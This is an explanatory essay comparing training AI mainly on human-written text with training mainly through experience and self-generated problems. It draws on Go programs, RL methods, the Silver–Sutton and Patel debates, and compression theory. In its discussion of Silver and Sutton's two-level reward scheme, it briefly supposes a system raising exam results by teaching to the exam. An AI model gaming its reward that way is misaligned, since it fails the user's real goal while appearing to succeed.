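# Human-written text or self-generated problem solving as the route to general AI

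## The two routes and the terms needed to compare them

Most capable AI systems in use today learned first from text that people wrote. A developer trains a neural network (a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable weights) on a very large body of this text to predict each next word. The network then attempts problems and learns from success and failure. A minority of researchers think this gets the priorities wrong. In their view, general AI, a single system that can handle roughly the range of intellectual work people can, will come from systems that learn mainly by trying things and seeing what happens, often on problems they create themselves. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by Silver and Sutton, makes this case.

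The text route to general AI is to train a model mainly to predict human-written text, with other training added afterwards. The experience route is to have a system learn mainly by attempting problems and observing the outcomes, with little or no human text. The questions are which route handles unfamiliar problems better, what resources each requires, and whether the two can really be separated.

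Two programs that play the board game Go illustrate the contrast. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) took a general language model and trained it further on 100,000 pieces of Go commentary and 10 million positions from games between strong human players. The resulting model, LoGos, analyses the board in ordinary sentences and picks a move, and it can also solve mathematics problems and write code. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe a program that started out knowing only the rules of Go and learned only by playing itself, without any human games. It plays Go at a superhuman level but cannot do anything else.

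Even this contrast is not clean, because KataGo, a Go engine that learned through self-play, supplied the recommended moves for LoGos's 10 million positions. Part of what LoGos learned therefore came from the experience route. Fluent commentary is also weak evidence that a model tracks the board. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested a version of LoGos on 1,000 pairs of positions. The positions in each pair differed by one stone, and a certain move threatened a capture in only one of them. The model classified the move correctly in both positions in 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it labeled the move a threat in both. The study tested only one small model, which the researchers had trained further, so these figures may not apply to larger models.

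### How prediction and reward train a network

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Next-token prediction is the task of guessing the next token from those before it. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. Suppose the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the text continues with "all", and about 2.53 if it continues with "that".

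The training program then calculates which small change to each weight would have lowered the loss, and makes those changes. If they lift "all" to 0.60, the loss at that point falls to 0.51. For the next position the program supplies the true text again, whatever the model guessed. Over a passage with T predictions, the quantity to minimise is the average:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

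Here w₁ to wₜ are the tokens so far and wₜ₊₁ is the true next one. This average surprise is called the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A loss of 0.82 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. The loss cannot reach zero on real text because text is partly unpredictable. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledges that it does not know the lowest achievable loss.

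Pretraining is the first and usually largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error, in which actions followed by higher reward become more likely. The system acts on an environment, meaning whatever it acts on and gets observations and rewards from: a game, a code interpreter, the physical world. The rule by which it chooses its next action or token is its policy, and here that rule is a neural network. A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check computes, for instance by running code or comparing an answer with a known one. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, write the aim of RL with such rewards as maximising

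J(θ) = E[ r(o, a) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, a is the known answer to a question, o is a response that the policy itself produced, r is the reward and E means the average over questions and responses.

The policy update turns rewards into changes in the weights. For LoGos, Ma and colleagues used a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts succeeds and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely, with a limit on how far one step can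 move the policy.

If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. This is a big part of why the starting point matters so much in RL. Text supplies a correct answer at every token, whereas this kind of reward supplies one number for a whole attempt that may be thousands of tokens long. But the reward can favour a solution that no person has written down.

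Self-play is training in which a system supplies its own opponents or problems. Training from scratch means starting from random network weights, with no human examples.

In its technical sense, "self-supervised" learning includes ordinary text prediction, although the term sounds like a description of the experience route. Nobody has to label the data because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the next word in the text is already the correct answer. The dispute is therefore about where the data and the problems come from, not whether a system can learn without a human teacher marking its work.

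### Four questions that get run together

People who compare the two routes often treat four questions as one: who produced the data, what training optimises, who sets the problems, and what the system starts from. The answers can vary independently, and researchers have built systems with many of the unusual combinations.

Next-token prediction does not require human-written data. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a warm-up before training on text, in which a model does ordinary next-token prediction on the output of cellular automata. These are grids of cells that change step by step according to rules. The paper reports that this warm-up beat an equivalent one on human text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) disputes the benefit, having found that repeated passes over human text were more useful than the synthetic data it tested. Both papers study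 prediction, and neither has a system learn from the outcomes of its actions.

The training objective is a separate choice. In *The Go Transformer*, Ciolino, Kalin and Noever (2020) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue the written records of champions' games. It learned to produce plausible openings with no reward for winning. Dong and colleagues instead used rewards to train a model on human text. Their model reasons in words about what comes next, makes a prediction, and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. *RLP* (2025) also adds a reward for reasoning during pretraining.

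AlphaGo Zero learns from games against itself, but its training resembles that of a language model. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a loss with a cross-entropy term of the same form as the one for text, but the target is the move probabilities that the program's own look-ahead search produced. A second term trains the network to predict who will win, so the reward of +1 or −1 at the end of each game is also a prediction target.

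Problems can come from people, as with a collection of mathematics questions and their known answers, or from the system itself. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of networks that both start from random weights. A generator writes short computer programs, and a learner trains by next-token prediction on their output. The generator trains by RL and gets a higher reward when a program's output would move the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. This reward is meant to steer the generator away from both pure noise and patterns the learner has already mastered. The system therefore combines prediction and reward, and uses no human text for either.

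DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, skipped human-written worked solutions before RL, but it began from a base model that had already learned from a vast amount of text. The "Zero" in its name can make this easy to overlook. The starting point matters for judging whether RL gives a model new abilities or elicits them, meaning that it draws out abilities the model already has. OpenAI describes its own models in terms of elicitation, saying that pretraining creates the capabilities and later techniques, including RL, draw them out.

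The LoGos experiments show how much the results of GRPO can depend on the starting model. When Ma and colleagues applied it to general language models with no special Go training, accuracy at choosing moves levelled off below that of a program imitating beginners. The model matched the accuracy of a program imitating top amateurs and professionals when they applied GRPO after Go training.

Familiar kinds of system fall on the four scales as follows.

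| System | Who produced the data | What training optimises | Who sets the problems | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure text predictor (a base model) | People | Prediction | Nobody, beyond the next token of the text | Random weights |
| Reward for predicting text (Dong and colleagues) | People, plus the model's own reasoning | Reward | The text supplies them | A trained language model |
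| RL on human-set, checkable problems (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | The model, through its attempts | Reward | People | A base model |
| Language model that sets its own problems | The model | Reward | The model | A pretrained language model |
| Self-made programs (Cowsik and colleagues) | The generator | Prediction for the learner, reward for the generator | The generator | Random weights |
| Self-play from scratch (AlphaGo Zero) | The system, through its games | Reward, by way of predicting search results and winners | The system as its own opponent, under human rules | Random weights |

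Each of these still depends on people in some way. Cowsik and colleagues never updated the learner's weights on natural data, but they chose training settings by checking how well it predicted web text and DNA. They acknowledge that this let a limited amount of information from that data influence training. People also made the rules that define winning at Go.

The field's main focus has shifted twice. Until about 2019, the striking results came from RL in games such as Go, chess, poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2. From 2020, when GPT-3 showed that a text predictor could pick up a new task from a few examples, attention and money went to language models. Since late 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers have applied more and more RL to pretrained language models, the approach in the third row of the table.

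### What "better" can mean

Generalisation is success on tasks or situations unlike those in training. When the goal is general AI, most people care mainly about its breadth. Breadth is distinct from the highest ability a method can reach. AlphaGo Zero, for example, has extremely high ability but almost no breadth. Silver and Sutton accept that human data brought breadth which the game systems lacked, but they object that the field gave up a system's capacity to discover knowledge for itself, and with it the chance to go beyond what people know.

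The computation each route uses is hard to measure because it is unclear what to include. The total for the text route might include the centuries of human effort that produced its data, and the total for LoGos might include the training of KataGo. A developer who already has the text can reasonably leave out the human effort, but someone asking which way of learning is more efficient in principle has to count it.

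Time is also a separate term, because a route could need less computation than the other and still take longer. A program can play millions of games of Go in days because simulated games are quick, and more computers make the process quicker. A drug trial cannot be sped up this way. Silver and Sutton concede that learning from physical experience has this limit.

### What an ideal comparison would hold fixed

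The cleanest experiment would take two networks of the same design and size, both with random weights, and give them the same total computation. One would learn from human text and then from RL, while the other would learn only from its own attempts and self-made problems. The experimenters would tune both with equal care, repeat the runs, and test breadth as well as peak ability on tasks new to both. They would continue long enough to see whether an early leader stays ahead. To find out why one network did better, they would then have to change one of the four scales at a time.

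*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) points out that the largest models' pretraining data is opaque, so an outsider can't tell whether RL taught a skill or the text already contained it. To separate the two, the paper uses a small experiment in which the researchers control every training stage. This makes the source of a skill clearer, but the results may not hold at the largest scale.

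Tuning both sides with equal care is also hard. The usual test of synthetic warm-up data replaces it with the same number of human-text tokens and leaves the rest of the recipe unchanged, which can leave the text-only baseline poorly tuned. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* found that removing one ingredient from that baseline improved it enough to close the gap.

Comparing the two routes also requires a measure that is fair to both. Log-perplexity on human text favours the text route, which trains models to predict such text, while the other route avoids it. It also misses some large gains within the text route. OpenAI notes that letting a model reason step by step before answering greatly increases its capabilities without lowering its log-perplexity. Exams in English have a similar bias, because a system that has never seen language cannot read the questions, and a model trained on most of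 the web may already have seen them. A fairer test would use new tasks in a format that both systems can take in, such as unfamiliar games or raw sequences of bytes, or give both the same small amount of practice with the format first.

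## The arguments for each route and who makes them

Nobody has run that comparison for general AI, so the public dispute rests mostly on argument. Richard Sutton and David Silver make most of the case for experience. Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for that work. Silver led AlphaGo at Google DeepMind and now runs a company that aims to do without human data. The clearest arguments for text come from Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who interviews AI researchers.

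### Why experience might be necessary

Silver and Sutton published their essay in April 2025. Its main argument goes roughly like this:

1. The human data that could still improve a strong system is nearly used up, at least in mathematics, coding and science.
2. A system that imitates people can become competent at what people do, but new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are not there to imitate.
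3. Having people judge the system's answers does not remove this limit, because a judge will mark down a good idea that he or she fails to recognise.
4. Rewards taken from the world have no such limit, since they measure what an action did and not what someone expected of it.
5. Any fixed recipe for making artificial data soon falls behind a learner that keeps improving, whereas the learner's own attempts keep pace with it.
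6. So systems that surpass people in many fields will have to learn mainly from experience.

The claim about data is weaker than it looked in 2025. Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data alone was demonstrably slowing, but OpenAI reports that its models' prediction loss fell unusually steeply in 2026. Text may well run short, though. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of* cites a projection by the research institute Epoch AI that developers will use up public human text between 2026 and 2032.

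Rewards from the world can come from people too, so they need to be distinguished carefully from human judgement. In Silver and Sutton's example, an expert who reads a cake recipe and declares it good is prejudging it. Someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty is part of the environment, so that report counts as a reward from the world. Silver and Sutton say that experience and human data are not exact opposites. They object to rewards that somebody decides before anything has happened.

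By that standard, much current training already qualifies. When a language model writes a program and a computer runs it, the result does not depend on what anyone expected. The six steps therefore support the view that most of a future system's learning should come from experience, but they don't show that the system should start without text. The essay's examples started with human material. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs, and DeepSeek's reasoning model began as a model trained to predict text.

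Silver and Sutton come closer to arguing against starting with text when they discuss how systems think. They argue that human language is unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought, and that a system that learns to reason from human examples may pick up human errors. A system trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. They point out that getting past each stage took hypotheses, experiments and observation. But the physicists who overturned Newtonian mechanics had all studied it first, so the history shows that inherited ideas are not enough, but not that they get in the way.

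### Goals and ground truth

Sutton thinks text is the wrong place to start. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked him why a language model could not supply reasonable first guesses about how to tackle a problem, which experience would then correct. Sutton likes the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He replied that predicting text is not a goal, because the prediction has no effect on what comes next. Prior knowledge, he argued, is a first estimate of some truth that later events can confirm or correct. Without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say, so a language model cannot have prior knowledge.

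Patel objected that a language model in training does predict a token, compare it with the true one and adjust. Sutton replied that the true token records what a person did in that situation, so the model learns what it should say but not what the world would do in response.

That difference is real, but Sutton concludes too much from it. A lot of text reports what happened. To predict the results section of a lab report well, a model has to predict how the experiment turned out, if only at second hand. Its training text also includes both sides of a vast number of conversations, so it learns how people tend to reply. But the model can't choose what to try. If doctors give a certain drug only to the sickest patients, medical records will show that patients who receive it often die. A model trained on those records could easily infer that the drug kills people. A learner that could assign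 the drug at random would find out what it does.

The complaint about goals also fits pretraining much better than it fits today's models. Patel pointed out that language models trained with RL had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Sutton accepted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he replied that mathematics involves working out the consequences of assumptions, which is closer to planning, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. The disagreement is now over a testable question, whether text followed by RL can work when feedback comes from the physical world instead of a proof checker.

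In the Dwarkesh Podcast follow-up essay *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel describes imitation as RL with one-token episodes. The comparison is loose, because an RL system receives a reward only for the action it chose, whereas a text predictor sees the correct token even when it gave that token a very low probability. Prediction alone also gives a model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, because its guesses never become part of the text it continues.

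### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton's other main argument is that an agent has to keep learning after training. In July 2026 he founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. An agent's knowledge is therefore an approximation that the agent has to keep updating.

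A new employee is an everyday example of this. In the interview with Patel, Sutton says that people become useful at work because they encounter the specifics of their own job, such as its clients and colleagues and their preferences, which nobody could have taught them in full beforehand.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. It can use what appears in its current conversation, but it does not retain this for the next one unless some other system stores it. Patel, putting Sutton's case as strongly as he can, adds that most of the computation used for a language model goes into running it for users, and that it learns nothing while it runs. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models before he left to found Core Automation, also considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind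 pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new loses what it learned before. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his research group that keeps resetting a small share of a network's least useful units. Its inventors designed it mainly for a different problem, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn new things, so the claim about forgetting still needs to be demonstrated.

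Three people who train current models discussed the difficulty in September in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), which 张 summarises in Chinese in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said that after hundreds of small updates on worked examples a model starts to lose its earlier general abilities. RL updates change the weights much less, so they preserve more of these abilities but also add little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that a base model eventually saturates with continued training, and that this is why developers end up training a new one.

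A network that started from random weights and learned only from its own attempts would face the same trade-off between learning new things and retaining old ones, so none of this counts for or against text in particular. Patel thinks developers may be able to add continual learning to language models, for instance by letting a model trigger its own fine-tuning, though he says he is agnostic about how well this would work.

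The big world hypothesis also poses a problem for the experience route. Sutton uses it to argue against synthetic data (training data that a computer generates), which he calls "a big mistake". He says that any simulation of the physical world is microscopic compared with the real thing, and that somebody has to decide what data to generate, which brings human judgement back in. The Next Web notes that this objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, and that developers already use synthetic data heavily. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens.

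But AlphaGo Zero, the best-known success of learning without human data, also learned inside a computer. Its simulator was perfect because the world of Go is tiny. If Sutton is right about the size of the real world, problems that a system invents in software can prepare it for only a small part of what it will meet. It would have to learn the rest in the physical world, in real time. People who favour self-made problems and people who favour real experience are often on the same side of this debate, but they disagree about how much a system can learn in software.

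Oak Lab's plans follow from Sutton's view. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet* reports that the company wants algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data. Its long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters (adjustable weights) that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton says that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He thinks his route needs a learning algorithm that does not exist yet, so he is not proposing to scale up today's RL.

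### Whether reward is enough

Systems that learn from experience need a reward to maximise. In 2021 Silver, Sutton and two colleagues proposed the "reward is enough" hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward. They argued that achieving a simple goal in a complex environment takes many skills. For example, a system rewarded only for a company's profits would have to learn about customers, suppliers, prices and the law, and learn to talk to people, in order to do well.

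This is plausible as a claim about what is possible in principle, but it doesn't specify how long the learning would take. It also doesn't sharply separate the two routes, because Silver and Sutton allow the environment to include people and the reward to come from human feedback. A pretrained language model that learns from its users' reactions would fit their description.

A common worry is that reward carries too little information. If a system only finds out whether it succeeded, and it succeeds with probability p, each attempt yields on average

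H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is one bit when it succeeds half the time, and about 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Patel raised a version of this with Sutton, using the example of a start-up that pays off only after ten years.

Sutton had two answers. One is temporal difference learning, a method he helped to invent, in which the system learns to estimate its eventual success and uses changes in that estimate as feedback along the way. Write V(s) for the estimate in situation s, V(s′) for the estimate one step later and r for any reward received in between. Leaving out the usual discount for delay, the learning signal is

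δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, then takes a piece and raises the estimate to 0.7. The reward r is 0 because the game isn't over, but δ is +0.2, so the program becomes more likely to make that kind of move again. The entrepreneur likewise feels rewarded by progress long before making money.

Sutton's other answer is that an agent should learn from everything it observes. His agent has four parts: a policy, a value function that makes the estimates above, a perception component that works out the agent's situation, and a world model that predicts the result of each action. The world model learns from all the agent's sensations, of which reward is only a small part. Sutton is nearer to his opponents than the slogan suggests, because most of the learning in his agent would be prediction, as it is in a language model. But his agent would predict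 the consequences of its own actions rather than other people's words.

The more serious objection is that most valuable tasks have no clean reward. Winning at Go has an exact definition, but being a good teacher, manager or scientist does not. Silver and Sutton accept that the game-playing systems never crossed this gap, and they sketch a two-level scheme as one possible solution. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward that a neural network computes from signals in the world. At the upper level, feedback from the user adjusts that network. In symbols, the scheme looks for reward settings φ that maximise

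U(π_φ), where π_φ is the policy that maximises the expected total of r_φ

Here r_φ is the computed reward and U is the user's satisfaction with the resulting behaviour. The reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken if the user wants to get fitter, or use exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. A small amount of human feedback would then guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

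The design is sensible, but the essay reports no experiment with it. It also moves part of the difficulty to the upper level. A system can easily raise exam results by teaching to the exam. The user may notice and complain. Silver and Sutton expect such corrections to fix many bad rewards over time, though they admit that this isn't guaranteed. Where the user can't tell a good outcome from a bad one, as with a legal strategy or a new scientific theory, human judgement limits the system again. The reward network also has to interpret goals such as "improve my fitness". A pretrained language model can already do this, but a system that avoids text would have to learn it some other way.

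张 reports two more reasons for doubt from the September discussion. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that the teams that shape models after pretraining are large because people have to decide how a model should behave in countless situations. O'Neill added that nobody can state the goal in advance in open-ended science. He gave the example of the GPT models, which began when the researcher Alec Radford decided to predict the next token of large amounts of text while DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games. O'Neill sees that decision as an intuition, not the product of optimising anything.

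### The case for starting with text

In the post published by OpenAI, Pachocki argues for the strong form of the elicitation view. He says that learning to predict a very large body of data produces abilities that nobody designed or foresaw, and that everything after that mostly puts them to use. His evidence is the history of OpenAI's models. GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 learned new tasks from a few examples, and GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, which led OpenAI to train models specifically for it. More recently, after giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year, the company switched to a model that predicted text better, and the new model began to produce results that Pachocki calls groundbreaking.

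The pattern is striking, but it is not enough to support the whole thesis. OpenAI changed several things from one model to the next, including the amount of computation, and since late 2024 it has also applied much more RL, so better prediction and more RL arrived together. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss, so the thesis explains each jump only afterward. He also concedes that newer methods can blur the line between training stages.

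Millidge offers some support for the human-text route. He estimates that an intermediate stage of training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning already takes models about 80% of the way to the final result of RL. On his account, RL refines strategies that the model mostly has already. But models wrote much of that reasoning data, so the estimate is not evidence for human text alone.

Patel's argument is more modest than Pachocki's and therefore harder to dismiss. He says that RL on hard problems would never get started without the knowledge a model gains from text. If a network with random weights chooses among 50,000 tokens and the correct answer is four tokens long, its chance of producing that answer is about one in 6 × 10¹⁸. It would practically never get a reward, so it would learn nothing. A text-trained model might succeed one time in ten, which is often enough for RL to improve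 it.

Supporters of learning from experience can best reply that they wouldn't begin with written exam questions. In self-play the opponent is as weak as the learner, so even a beginner wins about half of its games, and the difficulty rises as both improve. Learning from scratch works when problems progress gradually from trivial to very hard, as they do automatically in games. One of the main disagreements between the two sides, which argument alone won't settle, is whether anything similar exists for science, medicine or running a business.

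Both sides compare human data to fossil fuel. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the comparison about pretraining data, and Dwarkesh Podcast develops it, arguing that fossil fuels will run out but that no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. In remarks reported by Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver calls human data a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves a renewable source with no limit. The two versions are compatible. Patel expects that a method with no initial knowledge will probably win in the end, and that if language models reach general AI first, the successors they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. He disagrees with Sutton largely about what has to come first.

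### Does a human start lock researchers in?

Replying to Patel, Sutton agrees that starting with human knowledge and adding scalable methods later doesn't have to be bad. But he says that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad" because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach and lose to those who work on methods that scale. He admits that this psychological explanation is speculation.

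*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short and influential essay, makes the historical argument. It describes a cycle in which researchers build their own knowledge into a system, and this helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes their approach. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He supports the argument with four cases, and what matters for this dispute is whether the winning methods did without human data.

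| Case | What lost | What won | Did the winner learn from human-made data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | Programs that relied on human understanding of the game | Massive search on special hardware | Learning played little part |
| Go | Hand-coded knowledge meant to reduce the need for search | Search combined with learning from self-play | AlphaGo did, AlphaGo Zero did not |
| Speech recognition | Rules about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, later deep learning | Yes, from recordings of people speaking |
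| Computer vision | Hand-designed features such as edges | Deep networks | Yes, usually from photographs that people had labelled |

In all four cases, the methods that lost relied on knowledge that researchers had written into a program by hand. In speech and vision, the methods that won learned from huge collections of material that people had produced. If those two cases tell us anything about language models, they favour the text route, because learning from human data at scale beat human-designed rules. Sutton recognises the ambiguity. He told Patel that language models are clearly a way to use massive computation, and also a way to put in lots of human knowledge.

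Go is the only remaining case that fits his narrower claim, and even there the lock-in did not happen. AlphaGo began with human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver's team then removed the human games and published the stronger AlphaGo Zero the following year. Starting with human games delayed the team only slightly, and it may have helped by showing that the general approach worked. Human data did become unnecessary in this one case, but Go has exact rules and a perfect simulator, so it is weak evidence for a prediction about general AI.

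Another reason for caution is that Sutton chose his cases after the results were known, to illustrate a lesson he already believed. To support a general rule, he would need to include cases where general methods failed. He has also said that the lesson describes 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70, although he was discussing what might happen after general AI exists.

A weaker form of his warning still seems right: a field that has invested heavily in one successful method will be slow to fund the alternative. But developers who began with text have added more and more RL over the past two years, which suggests they are not locked into text.

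### Positions in between

Several prominent researchers reject scaled-up language models without endorsing Sutton's alternative. One is Ilya Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence to explore new approaches. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he finds the generalisation of language models "inadequate" and is puzzled that they do so much worse in practice than on benchmarks. He suspects that RL training or poor data selection may be responsible. If he is right about RL, more of it, at least in its present form, could make the problem worse.

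Sutton agrees that generalisation is poor, but blames gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. It finds a solution to the problems in the training data, and in his view nothing in it favours a solution that carries over to other problems. Where systems do generalise well, he thinks researchers have fiddled with them until they did. Although he is the leading advocate of learning from experience, he sees the same problem in RL systems as in language models. Patel cited the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero had to learn each game separately. Sutton replied that its designers had never aimed for a single agent that plays them all, and added that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere." He expects future RL systems to generalise better once somebody finds the right algorithms.

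Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, shares Sutton's doubts about text but not his emphasis on reward. The Indian Express counts him among those who call language models a dead end. He has long argued that a system should learn most of what it knows by predicting sensory data such as video, and that reinforcement learning should play a small part.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, comes closest to accepting both routes. According to The Next Web, he thinks language models are more like ghosts distilled from human writing than like animals, which learn from experience, and he considers improving them a legitimate path. On this view, Sutton may be right about how animals learn but wrong that AI has to learn the same way.

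### What opinion and money can tell us

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report on the future of AI research with a survey of 475 respondents. In the survey, 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence. The question did not mention text or experience, although people sometimes cite the result as a vote against language models. Current approaches already included RL on top of pretraining, and someone who wants more symbolic logic in AI would have given the same answer as Sutton. The survey also predates a year and a half of rapid progress.

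Investors have also backed self-generated problem solving. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round in European history, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin write on behalf of Sequoia Capital, one of the investors, that the company is building a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. Three of the senior researchers the company has since hired worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program that began by imitating human games.

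A funding round of this size shows that investors see some chance of an enormous payoff, though they could reasonably invest even if they expected the idea to fail. Investors have put far more money into companies that build on text. As of early October 2026, neither Ineffable Intelligence nor Oak Lab appears to have published a research result.

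## What learning theory says about prediction, reward and self-made data

Parts of this dispute are mathematical. Patel's claim that RL would never get started without text is about probabilities, and one can try to prove Silver and Sutton's claim that imitation has a ceiling. Theorems exist on both points, though most assume learners and tasks much simpler than the real ones.

### Why prediction could produce general ability

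The usual theoretical argument for the text route starts from data compression. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that a method called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. Picture the numbers from 0 to 1 as a line. The model's probabilities for the first token divide the line into segments, and the token that actually comes picks out one segment. The probabilities for the second token divide that segment in turn, and so on. A whole text ends up as one tiny segment, whose width is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens. Pointing to that segment takes about

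−log₂ P(text)

bits, and a receiver with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the text exactly. In the earlier example the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, so the word costs 1.18 bits. Once training has lifted the probability to 0.60, it costs 0.74. As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes, the average code length is the cross-entropy loss, so learning to predict text and learning to compress it are the same task.

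This matters because the only way to compress data is to find regularities in it. The minimum description length principle, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, review, makes this exact. The best model H of some data x is the one that minimises

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model itself. Take 1,000 tosses of a coin that landed heads 900 times. A model that treats the coin as fair needs 1,000 bits for the tosses. A model with a 90% chance of heads needs 469, plus perhaps ten to state the bias. A model that memorises the whole list has nothing left to predict, but describing the model takes 1,000 bits. The cheapest description is the one that captured the regularity, and it will also do best on the next 1,000 tosses.

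The link between compression and intelligence is much older than language models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it to 1948 work by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The Hutter Prize has rewarded better compression of Wikipedia since 2006.

Solomonoff induction is the ideal case. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the 1960s. His predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and predicts with the weighted average. Now suppose that a program of K bits, which assigns the data x a probability μ(x), really is the source. That program is part of the average with a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ, so the average M satisfies

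M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ · μ(x), and therefore −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K

Solomonoff's predictor qualifies as general learning from prediction if anything does. It needs no prior knowledge of the subject and works for any source that a computer could simulate. Compared with a predictor that knew the source from the start, it loses at most K bits in total, however long the data goes on, where K is the length of the shortest program that simulates the source.

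Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because no program can compute the average over all programs. Its guarantee does not carry over to a neural network, which may learn only shallow patterns. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever's example of a detective novel, where a model has to work out from the evidence who did it in order to predict the murderer's name at the end. But with ten equally likely suspects, solving the crime reduces the model's prediction loss by only 3.3 bits. At about 3 bits per token, the total loss on a novel of 100,000 tokens is 300,000 bits, so never solving the crime raises it by about one part in 90,000. Prediction does reward reasoning, but only slightly, and probably not until the model has learned nearly everything easier.

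Some evidence suggests that the ability carries over to new kinds of data. *Language Modeling Is Compression* found that language models could compete with standard compressors on images and audio, which they had never seen in training. Strictly, the compressed size should include the model, because the receiver needs a copy of it. For a large model and a small file, the model would be many times larger than the saving.

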